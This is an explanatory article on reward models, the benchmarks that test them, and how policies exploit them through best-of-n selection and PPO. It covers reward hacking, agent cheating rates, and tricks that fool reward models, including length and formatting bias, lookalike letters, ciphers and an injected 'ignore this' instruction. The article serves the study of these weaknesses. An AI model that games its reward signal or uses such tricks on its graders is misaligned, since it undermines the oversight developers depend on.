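# Reward-model benchmarks and comparing how exploitable reward models are across sizes and families

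## What a reward model is and what it means to exploit one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks answers to a prompt, as a substitute for human judgement or for a check that an answer is correct. Developers of language models need a substitute because people cannot grade every answer a model writes during training. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

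A reward model learns from a finite sample of answers and makes mistakes about others. These mistakes matter mainly because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and some answers score well without being good, such as a padded answer or a wrong proof in confident prose. The first benchmark for reward models, RewardBench, appeared in 2024, and researchers have since published many more tests of reward models' robustness. Comparing the results takes some care, because "robustness" means different things in different tests.

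### Training on pairs of answers

Most reward models follow the recipe of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred answer and a rejected one (nine answers give 36 pairs). The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, whose final layer OpenAI had replaced with one that outputs a single number.

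To turn pairs into a training signal, the recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Give answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and answer $j$ a score $r_j$. The probability that a judge prefers $i$ is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Training minimizes the loss on each pair, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the human's actual choice. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$ and the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The gradient on each score would also be larger, at 0.82 instead of 0.18, so training adjusts the model most on pairs that it ranks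 wrongly.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5, for example, would give the same probability and loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. A raw score has no meaning by itself, so a 2.0 from one reward model is not comparable with a 2.0 from another. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstration answers averaged 0.

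The loss constrains scores on the answers in the dataset and, if the model generalizes well, on similar answers. It does not prevent a high score for an answer unlike any the contractors saw. The data are also noisy; OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) add in *reWordBench* that preference datasets are usually small, which makes a reward model more likely to rely on features, such as length, that happened to go with the preferred answers.

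A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, some developers train reward models on correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model scores every step of the solution, and its users must choose how to combine the scores, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. A generative reward model, also called "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that writes its verdict as text, usually after a prompt containing the question, two answers and instructions for judging.

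### Selecting answers and training policies

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, and a larger n only means searching more answers for a high score.

Reinforcement learning does change the policy. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers which scored better than expected become more likely. The loop then repeats with answers from the adjusted policy. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from where it started, so the usual recipe subtracts a penalty from the reward:

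$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is now 20 times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$ receives a penalty of $\beta \log 20$, or about $3\beta$. The average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over the current policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of $\pi_0$.

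Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of answers, and the standard formula for the distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though most papers treat it as exact. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat, which should normally be the case for answers of a paragraph or more.

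KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with PPO, though. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both when improving answers and when making them worse, and they advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), best-of-12,500 reached about 8.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while some PPO runs exceeded 150, calculated somewhat differently.

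### Exploitation, overoptimization and exploitability

The score under optimization is the proxy reward. The gold reward is the reference score that an experiment takes as the truth, usually the output of a much larger reward model, since human grading at that volume costs too much. Exploitation means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality, or while lowering it. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising and the gold reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it in nearly the same way and call it an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. (Theorists have a formal notion of hackability as well, so strict that almost any imperfect reward counts as hackable.)

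A policy can start exploiting a reward model before overoptimization begins. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold reward as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the reward model, and that gap can open while both rewards are still rising.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a toy example small enough to work through by hand. A policy has three possible answers. It gives two of them 49% of the time each and the remaining one 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and, for the rare answer, 0.4. The reward model mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that the rare answer has in abundance, and its scores come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. So the worst answer lands narrowly on top. The paper uses the example for KL-penalized training, but best-of-n makes the arithmetic easier:

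| n | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 1,024 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At n = 4, selection mostly filters out the 0.6 answer, and quality goes up. At n = 64, the rare answer appears at least once in 73% of draws and is selected whenever it appears. The proxy reward keeps rising as n grows.

Exploitability is how much exploitation a reward model allows for a given policy, optimizer and optimization budget. The definition needs all three conditions. For example, selecting answers with the reward model in the table helps at n = 4 but does harm at n = 64, and it would do no harm at any n if the policy never wrote the rare answer.

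"Reward hacking" also refers to cheating by AI agents. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, detected such cheating in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports it in 57.1% of runs on tasks with planted shortcuts. These rates measure how a policy behaves, whereas exploitability is a weakness of the scorer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues against pooling the two into one rate.

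### Three meanings of robustness

People often call a reward model "robust" if it ranks hard answers correctly. Benchmark accuracy measures this as the share of test items on which the model scores the correct answer above every incorrect one. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets three wrong answers against each right one, so guessing earns 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Accuracy can fall much further, even between tests of the same skill. *AceMath* (2024) reports that many reward models with over 95% on RewardBench's mathematics problems scored only 20% to 37% on another benchmark, RewardMATH. Part of that drop arises because RewardMATH also has more than one wrong answer per problem, which lowers the score expected from guessing.

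*HARVE* (2026) addresses robustness against reward hacking, but it still uses this kind of ranking test. Each of its 1,203 pairs has a sound answer and a doctored one of the same length and structure that contains a single trick, such as an appeal to a fake authority. No policy searches for new doctored answers, however well chosen the existing ones may be.

Other authors mean stability, which requires that harmless changes to the text not change the scores. Wu and colleagues define it that way but mostly test a slightly weaker condition, that the ranking of two answers stays the same when both are changed in the same way. (Wrapping an answer in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair.) One of their tests bears on the mathematics scores above, because in RewardBench's mathematics problems the right answer always came in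 one layout and the wrong answer in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the layouts, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy was presumably due to formatting.

Developers usually want a reward model that yields a good policy when they optimize against it. Malik and colleagues found that picking the reward model with the highest benchmark score does not ensure this. One reason is that policies can turn out significantly worse when the reward model's lineage (the chain of base and fine-tuned models it descends from) differs from their own.

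A reward model can do well on stability and terribly under optimization. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) distinguish four criteria for process reward models: indifference to style, sensitivity to broken logic, resistance to text that an attacker has optimized, and improvement in true accuracy when a policy trains on the reward. Rewording moved nearly all scores from the two models they tested by less than 0.1. But when they trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics with the process reward as its only feedback, the reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A policy that small would probably fail most of these problems anyway, so the low accuracy proves little by itself, but the reward should not have been near-perfect alongside it. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other encouraged answers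 with so little content that there was hardly any step to mark as wrong.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) looked for the link between stability and optimization across several reward models. The change in accuracy under altered inputs had a correlation of only -0.26 (p = 0.47) with the win rate of the resulting policies. These figures imply a sample of about ten reward models, where a correlation has to reach roughly 0.65 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real link. The paper's own measure, which tracks the reward model's whole distribution of confidence and not just the flipped rankings, did correlate strongly with how the policies performed.

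### A flaw in one answer out of 200

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it scores any answer with a certain flaw, such as a made-up citation, above all others. If 1 in 200 of a policy's answers has the flaw, then in a benchmark of 2,000 pairs whose wrong answers come from that policy, about ten would have it, and the reward model's accuracy would be about 99.5%. For a more typical reward model with an accuracy around 80%, the same flaw would lower accuracy by at most half a point, which is less than the standard error of 0.9 points on a benchmark of that size.

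Best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n samples has the flaw. That happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p = 0.005$:

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns a flawed answer | KL divergence by the formula (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2% | 0.64 |
| 64 | 27% | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 99% | 5.93 |

A second reward model might have a benchmark accuracy of only 80%, but make all its errors on pairs where the two answers are almost equally good. It looks far worse than the 99.5% model on the benchmark, yet the two perform about equally well at n = 4. At n = 1,024, the 80% model picks an answer close to the best available, while the 99.5% model almost always picks one with a made-up citation.

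A stability test would probably miss the flaw too, because a flawed answer keeps the same high score after rewording if the citation is still there.

PPO can find the same flaw, since a batch of a few hundred answers will usually contain an example. How often the policy then gives flawed answers depends on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. In theory, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If flawed answers score 1 and all others score 0, flawed answers make up 43% of that policy's output at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

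## Benchmarks that score reward models on fixed sets of answers

Comparing reward models by benchmark accuracy takes the least compute, because nobody has to train a policy. According to Malik and colleagues, an average reward model with 8 billion parameters (8B) takes about eight minutes to run on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, and a 70B model takes about half an hour. Developers can therefore score every reward model they train, so accuracy figures are plentiful for many sizes and families. The usefulness of these figures depends on where the benchmark's right and wrong answers came from.

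### How RewardBench works

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow. It pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and most of the prompts come from existing test sets. For the easiest chat questions, the better answer comes from a strong model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the worse one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Programming questions pair a working program with a buggy version, and mathematics questions pair a human reference solution with a language model's wrong one. Some of the harder pairs come from LLMBar, an earlier test for language models that act as judges. In these pairs, the rejected answer may be well written but respond to a slightly different question.

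The next step is to check that the answer labeled better really is better. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a verifiable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false fact in the worse answer, and had people verify the answers. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. With two answers per prompt, guessing gets 50%.

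The 2,985 pairs fall into four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). In 250 of the Safety pairs, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the helpful answer is the correct one, so a reward model that scores refusals higher regardless of the prompt loses points. The overall score is the average of the four section scores, so a pair in Chat counts about four times as much as a typical pair in Reasoning.

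In 2024 the overall score also included a fifth section of older preference data at half weight. Later papers often leave this section out, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does, which affects comparisons of overall scores across papers. The leader in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 with the fifth section and would have scored 90.8 without it.

### Why RewardBench scores became hard to tell apart

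ArmoRM scored 89.0 and led the next model by 3.3 points. By October 1, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reported 94.1 for a 70B reward model, the best of more than 140 at the time. In July 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) listed four earlier scalar models with scores between 93.9 and 95.1. Sampling error at that level is about half a point per model, so the scores don't reliably rank the four.

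Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or used very similar training data.

Some reward models had trained on prompts from RewardBench. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, natolambert, one of the benchmark's developers, counted the prompts that overlap with a popular training set of 80,000 preference pairs. The counts add up to 673 of the 2,985 prompts, including 233 of the 447 in mathematics. It is hard to say how much this raised any model's score, because the script treats any shared run of seven words as a match, and the training set may pair the same prompt with different answers.

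Another limit is that people often disagree with the labels. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, asked three annotators to compare a sample of pairs from RewardBench, and for helpfulness the annotators agreed with its labels only 74.8% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes, since a careful developer can know about a subtle error that an annotator overlooks. But a reward model that scores 95% matches the labels much more often than the annotators did, so further gains could come partly from learning patterns specific to the dataset.

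Reward models with similar RewardBench scores can score very differently on RewardBench 2. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, three reward models with 20B, 8B and 1.7B parameters scored 90.2, 90.4 and 90.3 on RewardBench, but 56.3, 66.5 and 68.3 on RewardBench 2. The smallest model scored highest on RewardBench 2.

### Adding more wrong answers

RewardMATH, which Kim, Kang and colleagues released in 2024, makes the test harder by comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones. This is closer to best-of-n, where a single wrong answer is selected if the reward model scores it above all the others.

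Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above a wrong one in 95% of pairwise comparisons, and its errors are independent. It will then rank the right answer above three wrong answers $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time, and above nine only 63%. The true figures should be somewhat higher, because the comparisons share a right answer, and a right answer that outscores one wrong answer will tend to outscore the others too. So even nine wrong solutions per problem could not by themselves explain the drop between RewardBench and RewardMATH that *AceMath* reported. The RewardMATH solutions must also be harder to rank, or lack the formatting clues that helped on RewardBench.

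Zhou and colleagues built pairs and longer lists from the same answers. They took about 3,200 prompts, mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had 14 language models answer them. GPT-4 Turbo then listed five key features of a good answer to each prompt and graded every answer on a five-point scale. The researchers paired answers with different grades and dropped pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more as too easy, which left more than 18,000 pairs. For each of the longer lists, called best-of-n lists, they picked a winner that had outscored at least two other answers. A reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above all the losers.

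The lists are clearly harder. On helpfulness, GPT-4o got 81.5% of the pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists, which is roughly what independent errors would give with two or three losers. GPT-4o also had the highest overall score, 73.8%. That lead deserves some suspicion, because GPT-4 Turbo made the labels and the two models may well share preferences. (Human annotators agreed with the labels about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness.)

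Larger models did not always score higher on RMB. InternLM2's 7B reward model scored 67.1% and its 20B model 62.9%. Llama 2 70B, a general chat model prompted to act as a judge, came last of the 19 models with 43.8%.

### How RewardBench 2 differs

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished human queries from WildChat, which reduces the risk that a reward model has trained on them. Malik and colleagues also made sure no prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. Otherwise, a correlation between the benchmark and one of those tests might only reflect shared questions.

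The answers came from 20 language models, and some came from people. A wide pool matters because reward models slightly favor answers from related models. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that reward models tended to rank their own base model's answers higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with answers from only one family could therefore favor or penalize reward models from that family.

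| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | How the developers checked the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | False statements, some natural and some made on instruction | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
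| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal | A language model applied a rubric, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | They respond to a slightly altered prompt | Manual check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | Plainly incorrect, next to several correct answers | Manual check |

In precise instruction following, an answer that obeys the constraint can still be worse than a good answer that breaks it. Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model to keep general quality about equal. They also removed constraints that made good writing nearly impossible, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. In Factuality, the second language model's check removed about 30% of the items.

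In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

### The Ties domain on a small example

Many questions have several equally good answers. If someone asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct color above every incorrect one and give the correct colors similar scores. The Ties score combines a check that all correct answers score higher than all incorrect ones with a check that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

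Take three invented reward models and a wrong answer, "brown":

| | Red | Green | Blue | Brown | Lowest correct minus brown | Highest minus lowest correct | First check | Second check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Pass | Fail |
| Model B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | Pass | Pass |
| Model C | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | -0.1 | 1.8 | Fail | Fail |

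An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish models A and B, because both rank every correct color above brown, but they would train quite different policies. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under model A raises the odds of "red" over "blue" by a factor of $e^{0.9/0.1}$, or about 8,100. Under model B the factor is about 20. Model A would therefore reduce the policy to a single color with no gain in quality. This is a mild case of exploitation, and a benchmark with one right answer per prompt would miss it.

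### Scores by size and type

In the June 2025 version of the RewardBench 2 paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, ranked first with 77.2. In a later version, an 8B scalar model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series ranked first with 84.1. All scores below are from 2025. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Malik and colleagues.

| Reward model | Type | Parameters | RewardBench 2 score |
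| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 8B | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April preview) | Prompted general model | Not public | 77.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 27B | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 70B | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted general model | Not public | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 8B | 73.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted general model | Not public | 72.3 |
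| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | Prompted general model | Not public | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Scalar | 0.6B | 61.3 |

The size of the domains implies a standard error of a little over one point, so the models scoring between 76.5 and 77.2 are effectively tied, but the first model's lead is real.

Public reward models differ in base model, training data and training method as well as in size, so their scores don't show that 8B is a better size than 70B. Two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B score 11 points apart. The older, lower-scoring one trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, while Liu and colleagues curated 26 million pairs for the newer one. The base model matters too, since the newer model's 8B version built on Qwen3 reached only 78.2.

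Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, with the same code and the same datasets at both sizes. In these runs the larger model always wins on the average:

| Base model and preference data | Size | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average | Average without Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 8B | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
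| | 70B | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 8B | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| | 70B | 80.8 | 36.9 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 72.2 | 70.0 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu data only | 8B | 74.3 | 35.6 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 63.5 | 64.9 |
| | 70B | 79.6 | 32.5 | 65.6 | 83.1 | 63.2 | 73.1 | 66.2 | 64.8 |

(Tulu 3 SFT is a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers.)

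The last column, calculated here from the domain scores, shows that most of the advantage of the 70B models comes from Ties. Without that domain, the gain from size falls to 1.5 points in the first comparison and almost nothing in the other two. The larger models are consistently better at facts and mathematics, which fits the idea that they know more, but consistently worse at Focus and precise instructions. Malik and colleagues tried many more training settings at 8B, and the table shows the best result for each combination, so the comparison is probably a little unfair to the 70B models.

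The effect is much clearer at smaller sizes. Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series with the same recipe, and scores rise from 61.3 at 0.6B to 68.3 at 1.7B, 75.5 at 4B and 78.2 at 8B.

Comparing scalar models with prompted general models is harder because the prompt affects the result. Malik and colleagues tried two methods and kept the better result for each model. In one, the model sees all four answers and picks the best. In the other, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a right answer that ties for the top rating earns partial credit. Ties are common because the models tend to reuse the same few ratings.

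Neither prompted nor scalar models have consistently higher average scores, but they are strong in different categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 55% on precise instruction following, where none of the listed scalar models exceeded 45%. The best scalar models scored higher on Safety and Focus, often above 90%.

Small general models seem to need training to judge answers well. In June 2026, *Beyond Rubrics* reported that Qwen3-4B scored 55.8 on RewardBench 2, excluding Ties, when given the four answers and simply asked to choose the best. It scored 26.7 on precise instructions, where guessing would score about 25. The Skywork scalar model of the same size, also from the Qwen3 family, scored 75.5 a year earlier. *Beyond Rubrics* set aside 500 of the prompts for another purpose, but this difference in test sets is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points.

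### Benchmarks in use in late 2026

An undated Stanford database entry for RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, covers 188 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated. ICLR 2026 lists the same benchmark as *RewardEval*.

Researchers continue to use the older tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) evaluates a new kind of reward model on RewardBench 2, RMB and three other benchmarks, including the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has 32 answers to each prompt. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) uses the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models value substance over style.

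The newer benchmarks mostly cover specialized or longer material. A survey from August, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes Long-form RewardBench, which tests whether the length of a document or the position of an error affects the reward model's verdict, and Personalized RewardBench, where the right answer depends on a particular user's criteria. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) added a test for research reports in November.

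*LegalRewardBench* (October 2026) keeps the one-against-one format for legal questions. It shows each pair to generative models twice, once in each order, and averages the results. A model that always picks the first answer therefore scores exactly 50%.

*OSReward* (July 2026) departs further from RewardBench. Its 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read the record of an AI agent's work on a computer and decide whether the agent succeeded, with no other attempt to compare it with. This format can reveal that a judge approves nearly everything, which ranking tests hide because such a judge may still rank a success above a failure. Wrongly approved failures are the most worrying errors for anyone who wants to train an agent on the verdicts.

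### What a high score says about exploitation

A low score is more informative than a high one. If a reward model picks the compliant answer out of four only 45% of the time, best-of-n will return answers that break the user's instructions even at n = 4. The model misranks even ordinary answers, so exploiting it takes no clever search. A high score rules out this kind of failure for prompts and answers like those in the benchmark, which is useful for someone choosing among a handful of samples.

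A benchmark score on a fixed set of answers is much less informative about heavy optimization, which can find flaws too rare to affect the score. Outside its Ties subset, RewardBench 2 has 5,289 wrong answers in total, while best-of-1,024 sampling scores 6,144 answers on just six prompts.

Scores also depend on how developers produce the wrong answers. While building Factuality, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models make naturally than with errors that language models are told to make. More than half of the items in the final domain use the easier, instructed errors. A policy in training makes errors naturally, so the domain probably overstates how well a reward model would catch them.

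Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten wouldn't change its result on any benchmark described here, including Ties, where both sides of the comparison would grow by the same factor. Best-of-n would also choose the same answers. But in PPO with a fixed $\beta$, the KL penalty would be ten times weaker relative to the reward, and the policy could move much further towards answers with any flaw that the reward model scores too highly.

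## Benchmarks built from known exploits and harmless rewordings

A reward model that scores 76% on RewardBench 2 may err because it lacks knowledge, or because it favors some feature that a policy could easily learn to produce, such as length. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Several benchmarks therefore test for a specific weakness. They change one feature of an answer, hold the rest as constant as possible, and check whether the reward model still scores the right answer higher.

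### Subtle errors in three styles

In many older test pairs, the better answer comes from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) takes both answers from the same model, GPT-4o, in almost every pair. For chat questions, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into its own correct answer, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and programming, the benchmark uses one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed, chosen from many GPT-4o samples. In the safety part, the wrong answer to a harmless question is a needless refusal. Only the wrong answers to harmful requests come from another model, an uncensored version of Llama.

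The errors can be as small as one word. On a question about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

To test for this effect systematically, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in plainer styles. Each answer exists in a detailed version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists), a detailed version in plain text, and a concise summary. Three right and three wrong versions give nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts. The 8B reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM had these accuracies on the chat questions:

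| Right answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

The normal score (72.1) averages the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style. The easy score (93.3) averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. The hard score (18.6) averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Most of this model's difficulty comes from length. Markdown alone lowers accuracy from 66.1% to 49.7%, while a concise right answer almost never beats a longer wrong one.

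The style control isn't perfect. In the chat part, the two longer kinds of wrong answer are on average about 16% longer than the right answers in the same style, so even the normal score depends slightly on length.

A reward model that ignored style would get the same easy, normal and hard scores. One that looked only at style would score 100, about 50 and 0. A rough calculation can separate the two influences. Suppose that the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, in the same style, follows a normal distribution with mean $g$ and standard deviation 1, and that the more elaborate style adds $b$. Then

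$$\text{easy}=\Phi(g+b),\qquad \text{normal}=\Phi(g),\qquad \text{hard}=\Phi(g-b),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The easy and hard scores are enough to solve for $g$ and $b$. The first three rows below use scores from Liu, Yao and colleagues, and the others use scores from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper by Liu and colleagues.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, $g$ | Style, $b$ |
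| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.35 | -0.16 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
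| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.49 | 0.39 |

The fit predicts the normal scores to within about four points without using them. In 2024 the first model had the highest average among nearly 40 models, and style affected its scores slightly more than correctness did. The 340B model had a weaker preference for style but was no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. SOLAR instead favored plain answers.

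By mid-2025, hard scores were much higher. Among the Qwen3 models, which share a training recipe, the 8B model gives more weight to correctness and less to style than the 0.6B model. Replacing Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B adds another 16 points to the hard score, nearly all of it from $g$. The Llama version has almost the same preference for style, but it detects errors much more reliably, so style decides the result less often.

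Size made no visible difference in a comparison from *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A 9B reward model built on Gemma 2 had a hard score of 42.4, and Skywork's 27B model had 42.1. Both models are from the same family and were trained on the same public preference data.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared scalar reward models with models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model. On each of four preference datasets, the DPO model's average was 2 to 5 points higher than the scalar model's. Without the starting model for comparison, it was 3 to 10 points lower.

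### Rewordings that should leave the ranking alone

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh an error. For reWordBench, Wu and colleagues altered existing pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations use a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors, and the rest target programs, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. Seven were scalar models with 3B to 27B parameters, and three were generative models with 8B or 70B.

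Putting spaces around punctuation marks lowered accuracy by at most two points. Paraphrasing lowered it more, with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B falling from 91% to 75%. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a human reader would hardly notice, reduced a 70B generative model's accuracy from 92% to 59%.

The five models below all scored between 89% and 99% on the same items before the changes:

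| Change | GRM 3B | GRM 8B | Skywork-Critic 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B | Self-taught evaluator 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer shown above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 64 | 58 | 79 | 81 | 87 |
| Prompt written in a simple letter cipher | 66 | 28 | 77 | 86 | 78 |
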